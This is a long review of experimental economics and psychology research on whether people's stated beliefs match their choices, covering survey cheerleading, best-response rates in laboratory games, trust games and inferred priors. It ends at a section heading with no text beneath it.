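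One way to isolate cheerleading is to ask a question that needs neither memory nor guesswork. Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people unlabelled photographs of the crowds at the Obama and Trump inaugurations and asked which photograph had more people in it. Obama's crowd was plainly larger, but 15% of Trump voters and 2% of Clinton voters chose the wrong photograph. If the 2% is the rate of careless mistakes, about 13% of Trump voters gave an answer they could see was false. This is strong evidence that some people cheerlead, but the survey took place during a public row about those crowds, and few factual questions can be answered just by looking at a picture.

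Researchers can also pay people to admit ignorance. Bullock and colleagues found that when a "don't know" option earned nothing, people chose it for 15% of their answers. When it earned money, but less than a correct answer, they chose it for 46%. The partisan gap disappeared at the highest rates, when a correct answer earned $1 and "don't know" earned 33 cents. At those rates, a risk-neutral person should choose "don't know" only if she thinks her best guess has less than a one-in-three chance of being right. Part of the fall in the gap is automatic, because someone who says "don't know" no longer gives a partisan answer. But the result suggests that many unpaid answers were guesses, and that people knew they were guessing.

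If partisans know the truth and hide it, payment should produce more correct answers as well as a smaller gap between the parties. Prior and colleagues found that payment produced more correct answers in 2004 but not in 2008. In the 2008 survey, people may have replaced a guess that favoured their party with another wrong guess, as one would expect if they were unsure of the answer.

Anonymous answers could reveal insincerity without making people think harder about the facts. In a list experiment, one group sees several statements and reports only how many they believe. Another group does the same with one statement added to the list. If the first group believes 1.8 statements on average and the second believes 2.2, about 40% of people believe the added one, though nobody has had to say so directly. Berinsky used this method for the false claim that Obama is a Muslim and estimated that 37%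 of Republicans believed it. When he asked directly, 44% agreed, so at most a small minority seemed to be cheerleading.

Berinsky also let some respondents finish the survey five minutes early if they did not endorse the claim, a saving that Bullock and Lenz value at about $3. Still, 42% of Republicans endorsed it. These results suggest that many people sincerely believe at least some political rumours. However, some respondents may not care about saving five minutes. List experiments also give imprecise estimates, and some people may admit to an embarrassing belief only when they are anonymous, which would hide cheerleading by others.

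Gregory Huber and Omer Yair used a different approach. They asked people to judge how physically attractive political candidates were, and partisan differences shrank when people could express their party loyalty first. If partisans distort an answer mainly to send a message, they should have less need to do so once they have sent it. Researchers could add a question that lets people express their loyalty to an unpaid survey at almost no cost, but it is unclear whether it would work as well for beliefs about unemployment or inflation.

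The remaining approach is to see whether people act on their answers when they have something to lose. The evidence here is also divided. Alan Gerber and Gregory Huber found that consumers seemed to spend more after their party won an election, but Mary McGrath later traced the result mainly to unusual data from one state in one year. By contrast, Republicans were less likely than Democrats to enroll in health insurance under Obama's health care law. This suggests that they meant what they said about the law's merits, although someone who opposed it on principle might have stayed out without believing anything false about it.

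## Do people act on the beliefs they state in one-shot games?

Laboratory games remove much of the ambiguity in decisions such as turning down health insurance. The experimenter sets the payoffs, so if researchers know what a player expects her opponent to do, they can work out which action would earn her the most on average and check whether she chose it. In a one-shot game, players meet each opponent once and usually learn nothing about the results until the end, so they can't repeat whatever worked last time.

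### The best-response test

The payoffs below, in pounds, come from an experiment with 80 London students reported in *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Constant Sum Games* (Rey-Biel, 2005). One player chooses a row while the other chooses a column. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
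| U | 4, 8 | 2, 10 | 1, 11 |
| M | 5, 7 | 11, 1 | 4, 8 |
| D | 7, 5 | 8, 4 | 10, 2 |

Row players who faced this game, or a version with one slightly different cell, expected on average that 53% of column players would choose L, 14% C and 33% R. For someone with that belief, the expected payoffs are

U: 0.53 × 4 + 0.14 × 2 + 0.33 × 1 = £2.73

M: 0.53 × 5 + 0.14 × 11 + 0.33 × 4 = £5.51

D: 0.53 × 7 + 0.14 × 8 + 0.33 × 10 = £8.13.

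Her best response is D. Someone who gives C an 80% chance, and L and R 10% each, should choose M instead, because M pays £9.70 on average, compared with £8.10 for D. The best-response rate is the share of choices that have the highest average payoff given the player's own stated belief.

A player who chooses at random among three actions will best respond a third of the time, and with two actions she will do so half the time. To compare games of different sizes, we can ask how much of the gap between random choice and perfect consistency the players closed:

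(observed rate − chance rate) / (1 − chance rate).

If players best respond 69.4% of the time in a game with three actions, this gives (0.694 − 0.333) / 0.667, or about 54%.

One third may be too low a baseline. In the game above, the row player earns less from U than from M or D whatever the column player does. Someone who sees this and tosses a coin between M and D will best respond half the time without consulting her beliefs. The rate can be higher still when most people choose the same action and most hold beliefs that favour it. Suppose 80% of people choose D and the rest M, while 80% hold beliefs that favour D and the rest hold beliefs that favour M. Even if actions and beliefs are unrelated, they will match 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A researcher can check for this by pairing each person's action with somebody else's belief and seeing how far the rate falls.

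The test also counts a mistake that costs 5p the same as one that costs £5. Rey-Biel's players lost only about 31p a game on average by failing to best respond, although the worst possible choices would have cost them nearly £3.

### How often do actions match beliefs?

The 69.4% comes from the later version of the study, *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games* (Rey-Biel, 2009). It applies to constant-sum games, where the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total (£12 in the table above). According to Schotter and Trevino, the rate was 64.9% in games where the total varied.

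*Beliefs and (In)Stability in Normal-Form Games* (Hyndman, Terracol and Vaksmann, 2013) reports that 90 students in Paris acted on their stated beliefs 62.6% of the time in 12 games with three actions each. *First- and Second-order Subjective Expectations in Strategic Decision-Making* (Manski and Neri, 2013) reports a rate of 89% in a hide-and-seek game, where the seeker wants to choose the same place as the hider and the hider wants to choose a different one. This is the highest rate among the results collected in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* (Wolff and Folli), which also includes an experiment by Ivanov with both two-action and three-action games.

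Little more than half of choices were best responses in two other studies, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (2008) and Alempaki, Colman and colleagues' *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games* (2019).

| Study | Actions | Best responses | Chance rate | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manski and Neri | 2 | 89% | 50% | 78% |
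| Rey-Biel, constant total | 3 | 69% | 33% | 54% |
| Ivanov, larger games | 3 | 68% | 33% | 52% |
| Rey-Biel, varying total | 3 | 65% | 33% | 47% |
| Hyndman and colleagues | 3 | 63% | 33% | 44% |
| Alempaki and colleagues | 3 | 54% | 33% | 31% |
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | 3 | 52% | 33% | 28% |
| Ivanov, smaller games | 2 | 57% | 50% | 14% |

Most of these experimenters paid for accurate beliefs, and the table shows how often people acted on their stated beliefs even then. It also gives a benchmark for unpaid beliefs. If unpaid beliefs match 60% of choices in a three-action game, a researcher should compare that figure with roughly 52% to 69%, because even paid beliefs don't come close to matching every choice.

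Having fewer actions doesn't guarantee consistency, as Ivanov's two rates show. But people can be very consistent when the decision is simple. In a prisoner's dilemma where one player moved first, Blanco and colleagues found that first movers almost always best responded to their beliefs about the second mover.

How consistently people act on a belief may also depend on how definite it is. When Hyndman and colleagues' participants gave one of the opponent's actions a chance of 85% or more, their estimated best-response rate was between 70% and 85%. This makes sense because a player who is nearly sure of her opponent's choice only has to compare three numbers. But people who thought all three actions about equally likely also best-responded fairly often, and the lowest rate was for beliefs close to 60%, 5% and 35%. According to Schotter and Trevino, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found the opposite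 pattern for confident beliefs, so we can't assume that a more confident statement is always a better guide to action.

### Fourteen games in which beliefs and actions disagreed

Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's experiment is the main evidence against treating stated beliefs as the cause of people's choices. Participants played 14 games with three actions for each player, and stated how likely their opponent was to choose each action. Some chose all their actions before stating any beliefs, while others stated all their beliefs first. On average, participants failed to choose the best response to their own stated beliefs in almost half the games.

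A slip or a careless answer can make a player's action and stated belief disagree even if a single belief lies behind both. The 2004 version of their paper therefore uses a statistical model that allows for random error in both. In effect, it estimates which underlying belief best explains the actions and which best explains the statements, then tests whether the two could be the same. The test rejected that possibility, so random error alone could not account for the mismatch.

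People tended to choose as if their opponents were picking at random, but when they stated beliefs, they expected each opponent to respond to his or her own payoffs. The column player's choice in the table above shows how this can happen. If she ignores the row player's incentives, she chooses R, because her payoffs average £7 for R, £6.67 for L and £5 for C. When asked what the row player will do, she looks at his payoffs, sees that D usually pays him best, and reports that D is very likely. But if he chooses D, L pays her £5 and R only £2, so her choice of R contradicts her stated belief.

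Most of Rey-Biel's column players (87.5%) avoided this trap by choosing L. Rey-Biel suggests three reasons why consistency was higher in his experiment. The two players' payoffs always added up to the same total, the payoffs were single-digit or low double-digit sums in pounds that needed no conversion, and he asked how many of ten opponents would choose each action instead of asking for a probability. He changed all three at once, so his experiment can't show which one mattered. His participants still best responded to their stated beliefs only about half the time in the two games where neither player had an action that was always worse than another.

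People in Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's study acted on their stated beliefs 52% of the time, which is well above chance, so stated beliefs do tell us something about how people play. But a researcher who uses them to explain choices may credit people with more strategic thought than they put into playing.

### Noise, fairness and caution

Economists often assume that people choose the wrong option 5% to 10% of the time. That would mean a best-response rate of at least 90%, far above most of the rates in the table. People may make more mistakes when the options are nearly equal, and Alempaki and colleagues found that failures to best respond were rarer when they cost more. But in many of these failures, the options were not nearly equal. Failing to best respond cost players an average of £2 in expected payoff, in games where the highest payoff was £10.

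People's choices are also unstable. Hyndman and colleagues showed participants each game up to four times, sometimes with the rows and columns rearranged, over two days, either consecutive or a week apart. Participants chose the same action from one appearance of a game to the next only 66% of the time. If these changes were random, a fixed prediction for each person and game would be right at most about 80% of the time. The 63% is much closer to that limit than to 100%. The limit is approximate because participants' stated beliefs sometimes changed along with their actions, and such beliefs can predict actions better than a fixed guess can.

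Concern for other people could also make a sensible choice look like a mistake. A player who dislikes unequal payoffs may give up some money to avoid them while still acting on her stated belief. Alempaki and colleagues tested this with 100 students in Nottingham, who played eight games. In each game, the students ranked the possible pairs of payoffs from best to worst, estimated how many of ten opponents would choose each action, and then chose their own. The rankings classified 44 of them as averse to inequality. For this group, the best-response rate rose from 54% to 61% when the calculation used their rankings instead of their own earnings. For the 55 students classified as selfish, it was 55% either way. Overall, the rate rose from 54% to 57%, so fairness explains only a small part of the mismatch between stated beliefs and choices.

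Doubts about other people's preferences may matter too. Wolff (2018), in *If I Don't Trust Your Preferences, I Won't Follow Mine*, studied games in which participants could see their opponents' preferences. Best responses predicted behaviour much better among participants who believed that other people's preferences were stable.

Risk aversion did little to explain the Nottingham results. When Alempaki and colleagues assumed that players valued money at its square root, the average best-response rate stayed at 54%. But players were less likely to choose the best response when it included the lowest payoff in the game. Some may have cared more about avoiding the worst result than about risk in general. A smooth utility function like the square root captures that preference poorly.

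### Do people form beliefs only when someone asks?

Schotter and Trevino suggest that players may think about their opponent only when the experimenter asks. If so, a belief stated after the choice was formed too late to affect it. This would fit Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's finding that people think more strategically when they state beliefs than when they play.

Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2001), in *Stated Second and First Order Beliefs and Decisions in Normal-Form Games*, an early report on their experiments, varied the order of the tasks to test whether asking for beliefs first changes how people act. When subjects stated their beliefs first, 59% of their actions were best responses to those beliefs, which is 39% of the way from chance to perfect consistency. But asking first mostly had no statistically detectable effect on later actions. Rey-Biel also varied the order and found no clear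 effect on either actions or beliefs.

Alempaki and colleagues went further by keeping the payoff rankings and stated beliefs on the screen while the students chose. The students didn't have to remember their beliefs or form new ones, yet they still chose the best response to their stated beliefs only 54% of the time. Another 94 students played the same games without the preparatory tasks, and their choices showed about the same depth of strategic reasoning.

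Some of the inconsistency may therefore arise because people form beliefs only when asked, but that can't explain all of it. Players who have a belief in front of them may still ignore it and choose the row that looks best on average, or find it too much trouble to weight nine payoffs by three probabilities.

### Beliefs that change from one moment to the next

Wolff and Folli suggest that many people don't have a single belief to report. In their example, a woman bets a colleague a bottle of wine on her favourite football team. While they talk, she thinks the team has a 60% chance of winning. On the way home, she remembers that one of its top scorers is injured and lowers the figure to 33%. Over the next few days, she keeps changing her mind, though she learns nothing new. Her estimates might average 50%, the same as for a coin toss, but she would give 50% for the coin every time.

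In their model, a person has a range of possible beliefs and draws one at random whenever she needs it. She may therefore use one draw to choose an action and another to answer the experimenter's question. Suppose there are two actions, and each draw has a probability *e* of favouring a different action from her average belief. Her action and her stated belief match if both draws agree with the average or if neither does, so the expected best-response rate is

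(1 − *e*)² + *e*².

If *e* is 20%, the rate is 68%, even though she acts on her average belief 80% of the time. The 12-point difference comes from measuring her belief, because the belief she states is also a random draw.

On this account, someone who is certain that the chance is 51% will always draw 51% and so always choose the same action, however small its advantage. In a standard model of noisy choice, where people make more mistakes when the options are close, she would choose almost at random.

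To test the model, Wolff and Folli had 55 participants in Konstanz make 24 choices among four labelled boxes. A participant won €7 if her box differed from that of her opponent, a randomly selected person from an earlier experiment. Before choosing, she saw the choices of a sample of the earlier participants, which ranged in size from none to all 360. She then stated the chance that her opponent had chosen each box, and could win another €7 under the binarized scoring rule. Her best response was the box she gave the lowest chance.

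Participants' stated beliefs about their opponents were informative about the participants' own choices, though almost useless for predicting what the opponents did. When a belief implied a single best box, participants had chosen that box 68.4% of the time. Random choice would give 25%, so this is 58% of the way from random choice to always choosing the best box. On average, participants gave a probability of 25.4% to the box their opponent had chosen, about what they would have given it by treating every box as equally likely.

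More information did not raise the best-response rate overall. Wolff and Folli attribute this to a large sample making people more certain when it supports what they already thought and less certain when it contradicts it. To separate these cases, they checked whether the box a participant called least likely was also the one chosen least often in the sample. When the boxes matched, the estimated best-response rate rose from about 74% with very little information to 81% with all 360 choices. When they differed, it fell from 62% to 47%. The fall held up better than the rise in a more detailed analysis that also accounted for the cost of a mistake.

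Carelessness could produce part of this pattern. Someone who follows the sample when choosing, but then enters her beliefs without much thought, will often fall into the group whose stated beliefs disagree with the sample. She will also count as inconsistent, and she may be more likely to follow a larger sample.

A further experiment tested the model more directly. In each of six rounds, Wolff and Folli asked 58 people for their beliefs, waited seven seconds, and asked again without giving them new information. About half changed which box they named as least likely in at least three of the six rounds. On average, the two answers agreed on the least likely box 57% of the time. Participants earned money under the same rule for both reports, so payment did not prevent the changes. The wording may have encouraged some of the changes, because the experimenters said they were interested in whether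 estimates change over time. But that would not explain why people whose action had matched their first belief were about 20 percentage points more likely to name the same box as least likely both times.

In a third experiment, participants also stated a belief before seeing any information and rated how certain they were of their final answer. When Wolff and Folli used these earlier beliefs to measure the effect of agreement between beliefs and information, the effect disappeared. Simulations of their model predicted almost no effect in this design, but they ran them only after seeing the results, so this result is weak evidence either way. Participants were about 4 percentage points more likely to best respond when they were one standard deviation more certain than was usual for them.

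In at least half the rounds of the third experiment, 30 of the 110 participants chose the box they themselves called most likely, which was the worst possible choice. Wolff and Folli excluded them under a rule set in advance. Some of these participants may have misunderstood the game or the belief question, and similar confusion could lower best-response rates in other experiments.

If beliefs shift in this way, a researcher could reduce the error by asking the same question more than once and averaging the answers, with or without paying for them. In the two-action example, knowing a person's average belief exactly would raise the match with their choice from 68% to 80%, but no higher, because the choice would still depend on what they believed at that moment.

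## Can prior beliefs be recovered from choices, and do they match what people say?

If beliefs shift from moment to moment, a single choice and a single answer are weak evidence of how well people's actions match their words. Molnár and Heintz used 80 choices from each participant to estimate what that person believed about strangers. They then asked participants for the same beliefs directly, without paying for accuracy. The study was released as a working paper in 2016, and the Central European University still lists it as one.

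### Eighty choices about strangers

The 117 participants came from 35 countries and were mostly students. The experimenters randomly assigned 58 to begin as allocators and 59 as receivers. Allocators chose once in each of four situations. In each pair in the table, the first number is the allocator's payoff and the second is the receiver's.

| Situation | Option 1 | Option 2 | Sure amounts offered to the receiver |
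|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600, 300 | 500, 700 | 300 to 680 |
| 2 | 700, 200 | 600, 600 | 200 to 580 |
| 3 | 500, 200 | 600, 600 | 200 to 580 |
| 4 | 500, 100 | 100, 500 | 100 to 480 |

Receivers could accept whatever an allocator had chosen or take a sure amount instead. They made this decision 20 times in each of four situations, with sure amounts spaced 20 units apart and shown in random order. The allocators later did the same task, so all 117 people made all 80 of the receiver's choices.

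The allocators did not know about the sure amounts when they made their decisions, and the receivers knew this. In a pilot where everyone knew about these amounts, the vast majority of allocators chose the selfish option, perhaps because they felt less responsible for a receiver who could opt out. Nobody learned what the allocators had done until the end, so receivers had to rely on their prior beliefs throughout.

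### From a switching point to a belief

As the earlier calculation showed, a risk-neutral receiver in situation 1 who switches to the sure amount at 360 acts as if the generous choice has a 15% chance (*p* = 0.15). But she refused 340 and took 360, so any belief between 10% and 15% fits her choices. Using the top of that range makes the inferred beliefs about 2.5 percentage points too optimistic on average.

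Some people don't switch at a single amount. A receiver might take every amount from 500 upwards but also take 320, probably by mistake. Molnár and Heintz looked for the switching point with the smallest total error, counting each inconsistent choice as one divided by the square of its distance in steps from that point. The choice at 320 is nine steps below 500, so it adds only 1/81 to the total.

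They also had to allow for caution. Before the main task, participants chose among several bets, and Molnár and Heintz used these choices to estimate how much each person disliked risk. They then replaced the amounts of money with their estimated value to that person:

*p* = [*U*(switching point) − *U*(low return)] / [*U*(high return) − *U*(low return)].

For someone who values money at its square root, a switch at 360 implies a belief of 18% instead of 15%, and a switch at 500 implies 55% instead of 50%. In situation 4, where the returns are 100 and 500, a switch at 300 implies 59% instead of 50%. Correcting for caution always raises a cautious person's inferred belief. If the bets made people look more cautious than they were, the correction made their beliefs look too optimistic.

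Situations 2 and 3 offer a check that doesn't depend on this correction. The receiver faced the same two returns and the same sure amounts in both, so her attitude to risk should have had the same effect. The only difference was that generosity lowered the allocator's payoff by 100 units in situation 2 and raised it by 100 in situation 3. The inferred beliefs put generosity as clearly more likely in situation 3, which is good evidence that people were thinking about what the allocator would want to do.

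### How closely did choices and statements agree?

Participants made an average of 0.73 inconsistent choices out of 20 in each situation. Someone choosing at random would make at most one inconsistent choice only about once in 2,700 attempts. Beliefs that shifted by roughly five percentage points either way between choices would be enough to explain the 0.73 average. Such beliefs would be a good deal steadier than those Wolff and Folli measured. But people may have settled on a threshold early and stuck to it, which would make their choices look steady even if their beliefs were not.

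After the choices, participants estimated how many of 100 allocators had picked the first option in each situation. Molnár and Heintz didn't pay for accuracy, to avoid hedging. The correlations between inferred and stated beliefs were .34, .44, .45 and .40 in the four situations. So people who acted as if strangers were generous also tended to say that strangers were generous, but one measure accounted for only 12% to 20% of the variation in the other.

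Measurement error probably makes the correlation between stated beliefs and those inferred from choices look weaker than it is. If each measure correlated .70 with itself when repeated, an observed correlation of .40 between the two would correspond to a true correlation of about .57.

Stated beliefs were also more pessimistic on average than inferred beliefs in situations 1 to 3, and both overestimated how many allocators chose the option that was worse for the receiver. Participants expected 64% of allocators in situation 2 to take 700 and leave 200, but only 22% did. In their stated estimates, 45 of the 117 participants expected most allocators to choose the option that earned them more in all four situations.

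Uncertainty might explain part of this pessimism. People with little idea of the answer may guess near 50%, which is too high when the true figure is 22% and too low when it is 90%, as it was for the selfish option in situation 4. But a pull towards 50% cannot by itself produce an average guess of 64% when the true figure is below 50%.

Participants stated their beliefs after making their choices, so the experiment shows that the two agree but not that the statements predict behaviour. They had already made 80 decisions about the same allocators, and some may have based their estimates on the choices they remembered. The correlations might have been lower if Molnár and Heintz had asked for the estimates first. To test prediction, they would have needed to collect the unpaid statements before participants saw any sure amounts.

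### Why did people say worse things than their choices implied?

One possible problem with the inferred beliefs is betrayal aversion, a dislike of losing money because another person let you down. Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser measured it in 2004 by asking people what chance of success they would need before giving up a sure $10 for a risky option that paid $15 or $8. People needed 37% on average when chance decided the outcome, and 54% when another person decided it.

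A betrayal-averse receiver would accept smaller sure amounts than her beliefs justified, so her choices would make her seem more pessimistic than she was. Her unpaid statement should then be more optimistic than her choices. Molnár and Heintz found the opposite, so betrayal aversion can't explain the gap unless something else made the statements even more pessimistic than the choices. The evidence for betrayal aversion is also disputed. Fetchenhauer, Ehlebracht and colleagues (2019), in *The Relationship between Interpersonal Trust and Non-Social Risky Decisions*, compared trust games with lotteries in two experiments with 839 participants and found no sign that betrayal aversion guided people's decisions.

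The difference may arise because each choice was about one allocator, while the stated estimate was about 100 of them. The chance that a randomly chosen allocator is generous equals the share who are generous, but other experiments have found that people are more optimistic about one member of a group than about the group as a whole. If that happened here, both measures could accurately capture slightly different beliefs. Researchers could easily test this by asking, "How likely is it that your partner chose the first option?"

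Molnár and Heintz also consider whether the stated answers were after-the-fact reasoning. Someone who has turned down many strangers in favour of a sure amount may find it comfortable to say that strangers are selfish, much like the people who gave nothing and reported that others rarely gave. Or people may reflect more when answering a question than when making a quick choice, and reflection may lead them to expect more selfishness. This second explanation is speculative, because psychologists disagree about whether reflection makes people's own behaviour more selfish.

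### Trusting someone without expecting much

A trust game used by Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning gives another reason to doubt the inferred beliefs, one consistent with the direction of the gap. A player can keep $5 or hand it to a stranger. If she hands it over, the experimenter raises it to $20, and the stranger either returns $10 or keeps everything. Someone inferring beliefs from choices would take handing over the money as a sign that she expects the stranger to return $10.

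Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, in *Trust versus Rationality*, give figures from two such experiments published in 2009. Participants thought the chance of getting money back was 45% in the first experiment and 59% in the second. They said that to bet $5 on a $10 prize, they would need a 62% chance of winning in the first and a 75% chance in the second. Only 30% of participants were optimistic enough about their partner to meet their own requirement, but 64% handed over the money in the first experiment and 56% in the second.

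This mismatch could mean that people had misstated their beliefs. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011), in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, largely removed that possibility by telling people the odds. They first recorded what 77 Cornell students would do as the stranger, then sorted most of them into one group in which 80% returned the money and another in which 46% did. Another 75 students learned the odds that their own partner would return the money, and decided both whether to trust that person and whether to bet the $5 on a draw from an urn with the same odds.

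| Chance of getting $10 | Bet on the urn | Trusted the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78% | 70% |
| 46% | 29% | 54% |

At 46%, handing over the money returns $4.60 on average, less than the $5 a person could keep. More than half of the participants handed it over anyway, although most people refused to bet on the urn at the same odds. A researcher who saw only the decisions to trust would conclude that most participants thought their chances were better than even, even though the experimenters had told them otherwise.

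The odds had significantly less influence on trust than on the bet. The 16-point difference in trust between the two groups could have been due to chance, but 75 people are too few to rule out an effect of the odds. Dunning and colleagues accept that people trust more when they expect a return, but argue that expectation is only one influence, and often a secondary one.

Fetchenhauer and Dunning think that people dislike signalling distrust to a particular person. In another of their experiments, over 60% handed over the money when they already had a partner, but about 35% did when they would get a partner only if they chose to trust. Generosity seems a weaker explanation. When a coin-flip bet also paid another participant the same amounts as the trust game, 28% took it, compared with 25% who took an ordinary coin flip and 57% who trusted.

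Dunning and colleagues found a similar gap when they gave students the same payoffs as a trust game and as a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which both players moved at once. In the first of two experiments, students thought their partner had a 44% chance of acting kindly in the trust game and a 39% chance in the prisoner's dilemma. Yet 63% of students took the risk in the trust game, compared with 31% in the prisoner's dilemma. Many were puzzled when the experimenters told them afterwards that the two situations were largely equivalent.

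If Molnár and Heintz's receivers felt the same reluctance, they would have waited for the allocator more often than their beliefs justified, and the beliefs inferred from their choices would have been too optimistic. Their unpaid statements would then be closer to what they believed. The reluctance should have been weaker in that experiment, because the allocator didn't know about the sure amount and lost nothing if the receiver took it. But making the decision completely private didn't reduce trust in Dunning and colleagues' experiments, so some reluctance may have remained. We therefore can't tell from a gap between an inferred and a stated belief which one is wrong.

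### Would payment or experience make people less cynical?

The pessimism in Molnár and Heintz's results is common. In *Trust as a personal resource*, Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues report that about 75% of people in trust games are trustworthy and that participants underestimate this by about 20% to 30%. Senior managers at an international bank underestimated trustworthiness in all 51 seminars where the researchers ran the game.

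Fetchenhauer and Dunning attribute this pessimism to one-sided feedback. People find out when they have trusted someone dishonest, but usually not when they have refused to trust someone honest. To test this, the researchers showed participants 56 videos of people and asked whether they would trust each one. Some participants learned how trustworthy each person was regardless of their decision, some learned this only after trusting, and the rest never learned it. The pessimism disappeared only in the first group.

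According to a summary from the Association for Psychological Science, participants in this research underestimated other people whether or not they could earn money for accurate estimates. This suggests that payment would not have removed the pessimism from Molnár and Heintz's unpaid statements. A reward can make people search their memories harder, but one-sided experience has given them unrepresentative examples to recall.

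### Expecting others to choose as oneself

People often expect others to choose as they would themselves, which psychologists call the consensus effect. Among Molnár and Heintz's allocators, the correlation between their own choices and their inferred beliefs about others was .39 in situation 1 and .50 in situation 2. Selfish allocators almost never acted as if a stranger was more likely to be generous than selfish, whereas the inferred beliefs of generous allocators covered almost the whole range.

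This tendency can be rational. Suppose a person has no idea what share of people would choose the generous option and considers every share from 0% to 100% equally likely. Her own choice is then a sample of one. Under Bayes' rule, her estimate of the share rises from 50% to 67% if she would choose generously and falls to 33% if she would not. Two sensible people with no other information can therefore hold beliefs 33 points apart because their preferences differ.

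But it complicates the link between beliefs and behaviour, because a belief shaped by a person's own preferences can correlate with her actions without having caused them. People who had already chosen as allocators held much the same beliefs as people who had not, except for the inferred beliefs in situation 4, so having to act first seems to have made little difference here.

The consensus effect also seems at odds with many generous people expecting selfishness from others. Simão and Mata (2023), in *Self-other differences in social mindfulness*, argue that people base their beliefs about others' selfishness on their own selfish impulses, which could reconcile the two. Someone who is tempted to keep the 700 but resists may assume that other people feel the same temptation and give in.

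### The priors behind everyday predictions

Psychologists have inferred prior beliefs from unpaid predictions instead of choices. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked 350 undergraduates questions such as how much a film will take in total if it has taken $10 million so far. A good answer depends on what the person already believes about how much films usually earn.

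For films, a reasonable prior is a power law, in which most totals are modest and a few are enormous. The probability of a total *T* is then proportional to *T* raised to the power −γ, so totals become rare more quickly when γ is large. Griffiths and Tenenbaum assumed that people are equally likely to hear about a film at any point on its way to its final total. If it has taken *t* so far, Bayes' rule gives

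chance that the total exceeds *x* = (*t*/*x*)^γ.

The median prediction is the value of *x* that makes this chance one half, which is 2^(1/γ) × *t*. So a person with a power-law prior should multiply whatever she has observed by a constant. For actual film earnings, the constant is about 1.5, so she should predict a total of $60 million for a film that has earned $40 million so far and $9 million for one that has earned $6 million.

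Other priors lead to different rules. Human lifespans roughly follow a bell curve around 75 years, so the best prediction for a man of 18, 39 or 51 is about 75. The best rule for the reigns of Egyptian pharaohs is to add a fixed number of years to the reign so far. The students' typical answers followed the appropriate pattern in most cases, although they were unpaid and had been told not to make complicated calculations.

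Students' predictions of how long pharaohs would reign had the right pattern but were too high. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 35 other students how long a pharaoh typically reigned, and the median answer was 30 years. Based on historical records, people should add about 6.5 years to the time a pharaoh has already ruled. If a typical reign lasted 30 years, they should add about 12.4, which raises the predicted total for a pharaoh 11 years into his reign from about 17 to about 23 years. The first group's predictions closely matched those based on the 30-year answer. An unpaid statement of a prior belief therefore explained other people's judgements better than the historical records did. However, both groups only answered on paper and did not have to act on their answers.

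Griffiths and Tenenbaum had no reliable data on the true distribution of telephone hold times, so they inferred people's prior from their predictions. They asked people how long a caller who had already been on hold for a given time would wait in total. A power-law prior with γ = 2.43 fitted the answers best. With that prior, the predicted total is 1.33 times the wait so far, or about four minutes for a caller who has already waited three.

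The prior inferred this way depends on an assumption about how people turn a belief into a number, just as the sure-amount method depends on one about risk. Griffiths and Tenenbaum assumed that people report the median. If people reported the mean instead, the same answers would imply a γ of about 4. The chance that the wait will be at least twice as long as it has been so far is 19% under the median assumption but only 6% under the mean assumption.

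Critics have also questioned the assumption that people come across things at a random point. Films earn most of their money early. *The Dark Knight* took $158 million of its $533 million in its first three days, so almost nobody heard about it when it had taken $10 million. With a more realistic assumption, the best prediction would be lower, and the students' answers would look too high. A similar problem affects a question about predicting a poem's length from the position of a friend's favourite line, because people tend to choose the first or last line.

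The close fit also partly reflects how the results were presented. Any sensible person predicts that a man of 83 will live to at least 83, so predictions of the total are bound to look fairly good. When critics looked only at the number of lines of the poem still to come, the match was much looser. Each student also made only one prediction on each topic, so the medians describe a group. Some psychologists have suggested that each person remembers only a few examples. If so, no individual may hold the prior that the group's answers imply.

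### A game in which nobody knows the odds

Possajennikov (2017), in *Belief Formation in a Signaling Game without Common Prior*, collected both choices and stated priors. In each round, the computer made one player, the sender, either type 1 or type 2. The experimenter knew the true probability of each type, but some participants did not. The sender chose one of two messages, and the receiver, who saw the message but not the type, then chose an action. After the first message, action 1 earned the receiver 10 points with a type 1 sender and 80 with a type 2 sender, while action 2 earned 80 with type 1 and 30 with type 2.

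If *q* is the receiver's belief that the sender is type 1, the expected payoffs are

action 1: 10*q* + 80(1 − *q*) = 80 − 70*q*

action 2: 80*q* + 30(1 − *q*) = 30 + 50*q*.

Action 1 is better when *q* is below about 42%. A single choice therefore shows only whether the belief is above or below that figure, and a receiver who believes 45% makes the same choice as one who believes 95%.

In one version, everyone knew that the chance of type 1 was 25%. In the first round, 75% of the receivers who knew this and saw the first message chose action 1, compared with only 17% of those who did not know the odds. The choices of those who did not know suggest that most of them began by putting the chance of type 1 above 42%. Their stated beliefs were consistent with this. After the first message, they put the chance of type 1 at 56% on average, compared with 31% among receivers who knew the odds.

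Possajennikov also asked the receivers who weren't told the odds for their belief before they saw any message, and paid them for accuracy using the quadratic scoring rule. Of 56 people, 31 said exactly 50%, and the average was 54%. An answer of 50% is ambiguous on its own, but the receivers also acted roughly as someone with a belief of 50% would. In an earlier experiment with the same game, Possajennikov and two colleagues had reached a similar conclusion without asking for beliefs. First-round play by people who didn't know the odds was statistically indistinguishable from play by people who knew they were 50%.

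Receivers' actions were best responses to their stated beliefs 73% of the time in the first round and 80% over the whole experiment, compared with 50% for random choice. They were slow to change their initial beliefs. Their later reports fitted a model in which they began as if they had already seen about five senders of each type. After meeting one type 1 sender and four of type 2, such a person would put the chance of type 1 at 40%, while a simple count would give 20%. (Researchers also estimate starting beliefs from repeated play alone, but they then have to assume how people learn.)

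Payment did not make these reports very accurate. Over the whole experiment, senders and receivers earned an average of 37.75 points for each stated belief. They would have earned 38 by always answering 50%, and about 41 by reporting how often they had seen each type or action so far.

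## Do stated or inferred beliefs predict repeated play better, and does asking change the play?

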